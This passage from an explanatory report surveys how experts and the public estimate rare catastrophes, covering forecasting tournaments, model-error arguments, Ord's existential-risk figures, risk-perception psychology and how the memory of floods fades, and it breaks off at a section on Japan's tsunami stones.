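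Willy Aspinall brought the method to volcanology during the eruption of Soufrière Hills on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which began in 1995. Scientists there had to tell officials how likely various kinds of eruption were over the coming weeks or months. Volcanologists have since used it for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei in Italy. The method suits an active volcano like Soufrière Hills because the experts have seen similar behaviour elsewhere and soon find out whether they were right. It is less suited to estimating a super-eruption's worldwide death toll. Seed questions have to be about things that someone has measured, and an expert who is well calibrated on the thickness of ash deposits may have no special insight into grain markets after three bad harvests.

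### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get careful judgements about such outcomes ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions up to about two years ahead. Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In later stages the experts and superforecasters debated each other, with prizes for persuasive arguments.

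The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the others' forecasts and earned more for coming close. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but it rewards them for knowing the group's opinion, which may be wrong. Superforecasters scored better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers.

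"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in population below 5,000. The figures below are medians for the period to 2100.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| Natural causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
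| Natural diseases (separate survey) | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |

The natural causes in the third row include volcanoes and asteroids. Forecasting Research Institute participants could have taken a rate of one super-eruption every 17,000 years from the geological record, which gives about a 0.46% chance of one by 2100. The superforecasters' median of 0.05% therefore implies that at most one super-eruption in nine would kill a tenth of humanity, even if volcanoes accounted for all of that risk. That fraction may be right, but there is no record to check it against.

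The gap between the groups was widest for artificial intelligence and narrowest for nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to do so for the others. This suggests that many of the answers reflected a general view of how fragile the world is, as well as evidence about each hazard.

Four months of debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since no result would soon prove them wrong. Another possibility is that the debate was poor. Some participants complained of hasty notes and slow replies, and 51% of the experts dropped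 out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But participants in a follow-up study on AI still hardly converged, even though they spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives high priority to preventing human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could have raised the experts' median, though people who already thought the risks were high may also have been more likely to join the movement.

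Participants' answers also varied widely around the medians. Leaving out those who answered zero, estimates of the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes other than disease differed by a factor of more than 60,000 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Using the mean instead of the median makes the combined estimate about 130 times as large, because a few high answers dominate it. When the organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The effect is probably smaller for people used to working with probabilities, but the organisers did not test that. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts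 in low-probability domains".

### Who was right about the near future?

The organisers hoped that short-range results would show whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. By 2025 they could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and overestimated progress in some climate technologies. For example, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters.

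Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so a rule that always answers "no" scores well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the rule that extends the trend.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction or catastrophe by 2100, so the forecasts of the most accurate quarter of participants give no reason to favor 1% over 6%. More questions will resolve in 2030, but most of them are also about ordinary developments. The catastrophes in the others will most likely not have happened, which would again provide little evidence about whose estimates are better.

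### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

There is some evidence that experts can forecast more than two years ahead. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than non-specialists, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists did no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes (0.097 and 0.092), and accuracy there fell about 2.5 times as fast with longer forecasts as it did for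 nuclear weapons. Expertise seems to help where the causes are slow and visible, such as a weapons programme, and much less where a war or a political collapse can change the outcome.

The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and its questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. For about 12% of the nuclear questions, the event in question occurred within 25 years. A super-eruption has about a 0.15% chance of occurring in a 25-year period, some 80 times lower. Participants also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were recorded identically.

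Many participants also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. Tetlock and his co-authors used people's own five-year forecasts to calculate what their 10-year and 25-year forecasts should have been if the yearly risk were constant, and most non-zero forecasts were lower than that. An expert's forecast for the next year may therefore imply a much higher risk per century than the same expert would give if asked about the century directly.

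The 1997 participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war within the next 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put it at 11% and the other participants at 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. The ranking therefore depended on a single event that nearly everyone considered unlikely.

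### When the model may be wrong

A scientific calculation can seem like an escape from all this, since it does not depend on anyone's hunch. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities it is not much of an escape. A calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The chance a decision-maker needs also has to cover the possibility of a mistake:

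P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Take a report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far likelier explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

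One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never are. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. They also examine a 1999 safety analysis for an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. The Brookhaven collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the reasoning, which had ignored the effect later called the anthropic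 shadow. (They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk came out even lower.)

An error in an estimate of 50% could be equally large in either direction, but an error in an estimate of one in a billion can understate the risk by far more than it can overstate it. The weak point in the reasoning is P(X | not A), the probability of the disaster if the safety argument is unsound. An error in a safety report does not create a danger, and someone who thinks the disaster physically absurd could put this term far below one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors concede that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a tiny number, but not a way to find a reliable replacement. The best remedy they offer is a second safety argument that does not share the assumptions of the first.

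The correction makes little difference for super-eruptions, which have roughly a 0.6% chance of occurring per century. It would have mattered in Japan, where the 2010 hazard map gave the Tohoku coast less than a 0.1% chance of severe shaking in 30 years. Suppose a reader had thought there was a one-in-five chance that the mapmakers had set the maximum magnitude too low, and that if they had, a giant earthquake would strike about once in a thousand years, a 3% chance in 30 years. That reader's overall estimate would have been about 0.7%, seven times the map's figure, and most of it would have come from the possibility of error.

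### Toby Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher who made the model-error argument with two co-authors, later published the best-known set of estimates for humanity's largest risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 for a super-eruption, 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 6 for all causes together. The last figure is unrelated to the "one in six" chance of an M7 eruption. Cassidy and Mani point out in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* that Ord considers volcanoes 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets combined.

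These are estimates of "existential catastrophe", which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but not a famine that kills a billion people if the survivors eventually rebuild. Other published figures for the same hazards often measure something else.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Chance |
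|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy and Mani | An eruption with significant global effects | This century | About 17% |
| Rougier and colleagues | A super-eruption, whatever its effects | Any century | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | Over 10% of people killed by natural causes other than disease | To 2100 | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from natural causes other than disease | To 2100 | 0.0043% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from a super-eruption | To 2120 | About 0.01% |
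| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change | To 2120 | About 0.1% |

Ord's figure for volcanoes is close to others' views. It is just under the upper bound that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall derived from how long humanity has survived. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) quotes a version of that bound based on the whole genus *Homo*, of less than 1 in 870,000 per year for all natural causes, or about 0.011% per century. It also reports that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause extinction. Seth Baum objects that the bound leaves out the fragility of modern systems, which early humans did not depend on.

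There is less agreement about climate change. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of extinction from climate change and geoengineering at 0.0106%, about a tenth of Ord's figure for a broader outcome. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while Kemp and his colleagues stress that climate change could make other threats worse. Any estimate depends heavily on whether it includes such indirect effects, and a single percentage does not show whether it does.

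Ord's volcanic figure, divided by the eruption rate, implies that about one super-eruption in 60 would permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The superforecasters' extinction figure implies at most about one in 100. Roughly twelve super-eruptions should have occurred in the 200,000 years of our species. If each had a one-in-60 chance of ending humanity, the probability of surviving all twelve would be about 82%. At one in 100, it would be 89%. These probabilities are so close that our survival through all of human history is only weak evidence for one estimate over the other.

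## How people perceive rare and gradual dangers

Most people never see a hazard map or a return period. They judge a danger from what they remember, what others have told them and how it makes them feel. Psychologists have studied these judgements since the 1970s and found that people in laboratories give small probabilities too much weight, while people who live on flood plains or near faults often behave as if the probability were zero. This apparent conflict arises mostly because the people in laboratories have read the odds, while the residents have to learn them from experience.

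### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people estimate how often something happens by how easily they can think of examples. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it leads to errors when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one of their studies, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. In another study, people heard a list naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the one with the famous names.

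FORRT's *Availability*, a record of replications, lists a successful 2016 repeat of the letter study with about 2,900 people. The error is therefore well established, but its explanation is less certain. Tversky and Kahneman took their letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place than at the start of words, so someone who had noticed that most consonants are more common at the start would make the same mistake. The study with famous names is better evidence for the explanation, because a separate group asked to recall the list remembered more of the famous names.

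### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to real dangers. In one experiment, they asked 74 people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. As a reference point, they told some participants that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution kills 1,000.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate (car accidents as reference) | Average estimate (electrocution as reference) |
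|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

People overestimated most of the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones. This may have little to do with fear, since anyone unsure of a number tends to guess something in the middle. But that tendency doesn't explain why estimates for tornadoes were five to seven times higher than those for lightning, which killed about as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage had influenced the estimates. Over 184 days, their local newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. It also reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Explaining these biases to people and telling them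 to avoid them did not improve their answers.

People may not overestimate dramatic dangers more than undramatic ones, although many textbooks now teach that they do because the media cover dramatic dangers so heavily. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, combined the original American data from the 1970s with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes of death in all three, but people overestimated those causes, relative to undramatic ones, only in the American data. The combined evidence moderately favoured no difference between the two. The best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances.

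Pachur compared rankings, which can hide some errors. A person may also know that tornadoes kill few people and still worry about them. Even so, the popular version of the theory now looks weak. The original list also provides little evidence about the largest disasters, because Lichtenstein and colleagues left out causes whose death toll varies greatly from year to year, such as earthquakes.

If people do judge by their own acquaintances, they will usually underestimate a very rare disaster. Few people outside a handful of countries know anyone who died in an earthquake, and nobody alive knew a victim of an eruption as large as Tambora's. Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *The Five Neglects*, call dangers that people have neither experienced nor thought much about "virgin risks". They argue that such risks get too little attention before the first disaster and too much just after it.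 (How quickly that attention fades is a separate question.)

### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge how serious a danger is partly by how likely it seems, but also by its other qualities. *Perception of Risk* (Paul Slovic, 1987) summarised studies in which people rated dozens of activities, substances and technologies on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they were. Two groups of qualities accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. Slovic called the first "dread", which covers lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential to kill many people at once. He called the second "unknown risk", which covers dangers that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

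Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic saw merit in the public's ratings, because yearly deaths leave out things that people reasonably care about, such as whether they accepted a risk voluntarily and whether one accident could kill thousands.

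These studies were about technology, but natural hazards seem to differ in similar ways. *Risk is much more than a game* (2014) describes research by Maura Knutson and Ross Corotis at the University of Colorado, who found that Americans dread earthquakes and landslides more than floods and wildfires, although floods and wildfires affect many more of them. An earthquake arrives without warning and nobody can stop it, so it fits Slovic's description of dread well. Climate change fits "unknown risk" better, because its harm is delayed and its cause is invisible. That may be one reason it has frightened people less than its likely damage justifies.

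Strong feelings can also make people ignore probability. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. The students would pay more to remove the larger risk when the researchers described the cancer in neutral terms, but about the same for either risk when they described it in gruesome detail.

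Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported a similar effect in 2001. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Climate Policy*, suspect that most citizens and leaders would treat a 1-in-100 chance of a climate catastrophe much like a 1-in-1,000,000 chance, but they did not test this.

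### The number of victims

People also respond little to the number of victims a disaster would have. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics replied that the researchers had told people that even 200,000 was only about 2% of the birds, so the three versions of the question may have seemed similar.

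People also respond to the proportion of lives saved. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked students to rate aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. The students valued the programme more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, because 4,500 is 41% of the smaller camp and under 2% of the larger one. This makes it harder to win support for preparing for a disaster that threatens hundreds of millions of people, since any single measure would save only a small share of them. The number at risk is also too large to feel very different from a smaller one.

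### Described odds and experienced odds

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated how much weight people give to a stated probability p when they choose between gambles. They used the formula

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In cumulative prospect theory, the parameter γ sets how far the weight people give a probability departs from the probability itself. If γ is 1, the two are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, so a 1% chance of a loss counts for about 4%, and a 0.1% chance for about 0.8%. This implies that people should be eager to protect themselves against rare disasters.

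But the people in those studies had read the exact odds. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues presented the same choices to 100 students in one of two ways (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Half read a description, such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced before choosing one to play for real.

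Of those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, which is much like buying insurance. Only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons did so, and the rest gambled.

Much of the difference comes from small samples. Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explained nearly all of the difference, in which case many students had simply never seen the rare loss, rather than underweighting it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that some underweighting remains even without sampling error.

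The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It found a robust gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience, and small samples were the largest cause. A smaller gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability would predict. The gap was clearest when people chose between a safe option and a risky one.

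For real disasters, the sampling problem is much worse than in the laboratory. Suppose someone has lived in a town for 50 years and the town has a 1-in-500 chance of a terrible flood each year. The probability that they have never seen one is

(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905

Across many towns like this one, about 90% of people with 50 years' experience have never seen the flood. Judging from that experience alone, they would put the risk at zero. The other 10% have seen at least one flood in 50 years, so they would think it at least ten times as likely as it is. Averaging experience across all the towns would give the right estimate, but no one has experience of them all. Neighbours can't correct each other's estimates, because they have lived through the same 50 years.

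This explains how the same person can overweight a small probability in a questionnaire and neglect it at home. Publishing the odds may help only briefly. In experiments where people read the odds and then choose repeatedly, seeing the result each time, they soon behave like people who learned from experience alone. A homeowner who reads a flood map once and then goes twenty years without a flood is in much the same position.

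### Paying too much or nothing at all

Individual responses in these studies also varied widely around the average. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) had volunteers bid for insurance against losing money in a laboratory game. At higher probabilities, most bids were fairly close to the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. When the chance of a loss was 1%, the bids split into two groups, one at or near zero and the other at several times the expected loss.

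An average is misleading when this happens. Suppose bidders face a 1% chance of losing $40, which is an expected loss of 40 cents. If half of them offer nothing and the other half offer $1.60, then half ignore the risk and half overweight it by a factor of four. The average bid is 80 cents, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that people overweight the risk by a factor of two.

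In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, and they left the smallest probabilities out of their theory for that reason. One explanation is that people have a threshold of concern. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, describe people who ignore the consequences of a disaster because its probability is below the level at which they start to worry. When the probability is above that level, people think about how bad the disaster would be and may then pay little attention to how unlikely it is.

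Experiments have given conflicting results on how common each reaction is. In 1977 Slovic and colleagues found that people were more willing to insure against a likely small loss than an unlikely large one, even when the expected loss was the same. Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout (2009) repeated the comparison with real money and found the opposite. Laboratory volunteers also have to think about the risk because the experimenter has just described it, whereas people outside the laboratory can ignore a danger without deciding to.

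This kind of neglect can be very harmful when the consequences are extreme. Berger and colleagues give the example of an asteroid like the one that may have killed the dinosaurs, which has about a 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year. If it killed all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 to 160 deaths a year, similar to the toll from American tornadoes in the 1970s, but most people consider only the low probability.

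### Restating the odds

If people ignore probabilities below some threshold, one remedy is to state the risk over a longer period, which makes the number larger. In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther (2017) recommend replacing a 1-in-100 chance of a severe hurricane next year with the chance over 25 years, which they give as "greater than 1-in-4". The correct figure is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, slightly less than 1 in 4. They repeated the mistake in 2020. The error is small, but sceptics can easily attack a public campaign that exaggerates the risk.

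In a classic 1978 study of seat belt use, Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the tiny chance of a serious accident on a single car trip and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about one in three for a disabling injury. Only 10% of the first group said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39% of the second. The study measured only intentions, and most people in the second group still did not say they would wear one more often. By 1985 Slovic was arguing in the *Wall Street Journal* that only new laws would get Americans to wear seat belts.

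Later tests with floods are more encouraging. Cristóbal De La Maza and colleagues (2019) found that when people had to work out a long-term flood risk from a yearly one, one group badly underestimated it and the other moderately overestimated it. Telling them the long-term figure improved both their estimates and their insurance choices. Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther (2020) ran the experiments on hypothetical flood insurance that Chicago Booth described. They found that the effect of giving people the long-term figure lasted over repeated decisions, but that people paid less attention to the size of the probability when it covered a very long period.

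Changing the number may not change how people judge a risk when they have nothing to compare it with. Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people about a chemical plant whose yearly chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures rated the plant about equally dangerous whichever one it was. They could tell the risks apart only when they also saw detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers.

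Restating the odds over a longer period therefore seems to work best for risks that become substantial within a few decades. A 1-in-100-year flood has a 26% chance of occurring at least once during a 30-year mortgage. A super-eruption has less than a 0.2% chance over the same period, so using a longer period alone is unlikely to raise the odds above many people's thresholds.

### Getting used to the heat

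Unlike a rare disaster, a warming climate is something people experience every year, but each year is much like the last. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to study how quickly Americans get used to unusual temperatures. They measured how much people in each county posted about the weather in weeks that were unusually warm or cold for the time of year. People posted less if the same temperatures kept returning. Their idea of normal seemed to depend mainly on the weather two to eight years earlier.

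At the current rate of warming, 0.27°C per decade, someone who compares this year's weather with that of about five years ago would find a warming of only 0.14°C, far less than the usual difference between one year and the next. If the rate stayed the same, the comparison would give the same result every year, however warm the world became.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that unusual temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped mentioning them, so their silence did not mean that they had adapted. But the study measures what people find worth posting, and someone who no longer comments on a hot week may still believe that the climate is changing.

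Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different kind of record makes climate change easier to see. They showed some people a graph of a town's rising winter temperatures and showed others whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same trend, but people who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be greater. In experiments with 799 people, the average difference was 0.4 standard deviations, which puts a typical person in the lake group above about two-thirds of the temperature group.

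The researchers found that the record of whether a lake froze each winter creates an illusion of a sudden shift. When winter temperatures hover around freezing, a small rise turns a lake that usually freezes into one that rarely does, and people see a "before" and an "after". This finding is useful for designing graphs, but presenting the data this way works partly by replacing one false impression with another. A higher rating on a questionnaire is also very different from support for a carbon tax.

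People also misunderstand how the warming builds up. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air like water in a bath, so its level rises as long as more flows in than out. Wagner and Zeckhauser point out that even educated people confuse the inflow with the level. In 2007 John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to sketch the emissions that would keep carbon dioxide in the air steady. Most drew emissions that stayed well above what oceans and plants remove. To someone who makes this mistake, a year of flat emissions looks like a solved problem, and waiting for clear damage before acting seems safe.

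### Does climate change feel distant?

A popular explanation for weak action on climate change is that people think of it as something that will happen later, to strangers, in other countries, and perhaps not at all. Psychologists call this psychological distance. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2012) found some support for this explanation in a British survey, in which people who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. Many campaigns have therefore tried to make climate change feel closer by using local examples.

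Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and found that most people in most surveys already see climate change as happening now and affecting their own area. Studies of whether seeing it as distant reduces action gave mixed results, and most experiments that made it feel closer did not make people more willing to act. Even the British survey's results were less clear than its reputation suggests, because people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more prepared to save energy.

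Americans still see climate change as a somewhat distant danger. Surveys regularly find that more of them expect it to harm future generations than expect it to harm themselves. This is a difference of degree, and they may well be right that future generations face more harm.

Powerlessness probably explains inaction on climate change better than distance does. Wagner and Zeckhauser use the term "cognitive dismissal" for pushing a problem out of mind because it is too distant, too hard or beyond one's influence. Only the first reason is about distance. They also cite a poll from around 2010 in which 74% of American adults believed the world had warmed and 86% wanted limits on air pollution from businesses. A person can accept all of this and still see that their own emissions make no noticeable difference, however close the problem is.

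The same researchers suggest that people also want complete solutions. Cutting a risk from 3% to zero feels more valuable than cutting it from 10% to 3%, although the second removes more than twice as much risk. Climate policy can only reduce the chance of the worst outcomes, so it never offers the satisfaction of eliminating a risk.

### Six biases, and how to test them

Meyer and Kunreuther summarize much of this research as six biases that lead people to prepare too little. They propose a "behavioral risk audit", in which planners work out how each bias might affect people facing a particular hazard and then choose remedies. Their main example is flooding.

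| Bias | How it might affect a homeowner | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia (looking only a short way ahead) | Refuses to pay now for protection that would save money later | A long-term loan that spreads the cost |
| Amnesia (forgetting past disasters) | Cancels flood insurance after a few dry years | Policies lasting several years that renew automatically |
| Optimism (underestimating the chance of harm) | Thinks insurance is poor value | Stating the risk over a longer period |
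| Inertia (keeping things as they are) | Never gets round to buying insurance | Including insurance unless the owner opts out |
| Simplification (using only a few of the facts) | Knows little about the local flood risk | Clearer information, with examples of flood damage |
| Herding (copying others) | Has no insurance because the neighbours have none | Seals of approval for well-protected homes |

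The list is practical because it is meant to help work around mistakes that people will go on making. But it can explain almost anything after the fact. A family without flood insurance might be showing any of the six biases, while a family with insurance may have copied the neighbours (herding) or let an old policy renew (inertia). Because the list fits both outcomes equally well, it doesn't help anyone predict which will happen.

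The list also leaves little room for good reasons not to prepare. A family that expects to move in five years faces only a 5% chance of a 1-in-100-year flood in that time, and some families cannot afford the premium. From the outside, both look like myopia. The audit does not solve this problem, because under it planners imagine how all six biases would appear but do not check which are present. In the version that Kunreuther and Meyer published in 2020, planners then rank the remedies by the available resources and by how well the remedies work together, without considering the strength of the evidence for each bias.

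Researchers can still test individual biases if they say in advance what each one predicts. If inertia is the main obstacle, changing the default option should change what people buy even if their beliefs about the risk stay the same. Something close to this happened when New Jersey and Pennsylvania introduced a cheaper car insurance policy that limited the right to sue after an accident. About 20% of drivers paid extra for the full right to sue in New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, while about 75% kept the full right in Pennsylvania, where it was the default. Eric Johnson and colleagues, including Kunreuther, reported this in 1993 and found a similar effect when they gave volunteers the same choice in an experiment.

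## How attention fades after a disaster and what voters reward

People pay most attention to a hazard just after it has done damage, and politicians need that attention to win support for protection. Researchers have measured how long the attention lasts by looking at what people do after floods. They usually find that a flood's effect on behavior fades within years or decades, well before the next extreme flood is likely.

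### Flood insurance after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched federal flood insurance records from across the United States with floods that a president had declared disasters. The main analysis covers 1990 to 2007 and compares policies per person in each flooded community with the level in the year before the flood.

The number of insurance policies rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked the next year at 9% above the earlier level. Even then, most uninsured households stayed uninsured. The number then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. The same rise and fall followed when a community flooded again.

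Prices do not explain the pattern, because the federal programme charges almost the same before and after a flood. A sensible estimate of risk from past floods does not explain it either. If a resident judges the risk from a 50-year flood record, a new flood makes up 1/51 of that record at first and 1/60 nine years later. Its influence should therefore shrink by about 15%, but in the data it disappeared.

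News coverage seems to matter more. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded one did, whether or not the two had similar flood histories.

It is less clear that people forget. Some may move away, and newcomers may never hear about the flood. The effect faded faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which supports this explanation, but counties with many newcomers did not differ clearly from those with few. Gallagher's data are policy counts by community, so they don't identify who cancelled.

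Part of the initial jump is also compulsory, since households that accept certain federal disaster grants must buy flood insurance. Carolyn Kousky (2017) found that a hurricane raised the number of policies on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts by 7.2%, an effect that vanished within three years. Most of the increase linked to grants came from this rule. Gallagher's 9% therefore probably overstates how much people's beliefs changed.

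### Nine centuries of Czech villages

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked much further back by studying where people founded settlements, a choice made once, unlike household insurance, which can be cancelled every year. They took 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the decades around seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse.

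Settlements founded in the 25 years after a flood stood higher, on average, than those founded in the 25 years before it, but in the next 25 years people went back to building about as low as before. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and that written chronicles did little to change where people built.

The figure of 25 years is rough, because the researchers divided time into 25-year steps and could not have detected a change after 15 or 35 years. They found an even larger shift to higher ground in their control area, outside the Vltava basin. They explain this by saying that many of the floods hit other Czech rivers too, which is plausible but leaves the study without an unflooded comparison.

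Founders may also have remembered the floods and accepted the risk, because a village needs water every day and an extreme flood comes only once in several generations. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, as safe land became scarce, people built about 10 to 15% of new settlements in flood zones even after major floods.

### Japan's tsunami stones

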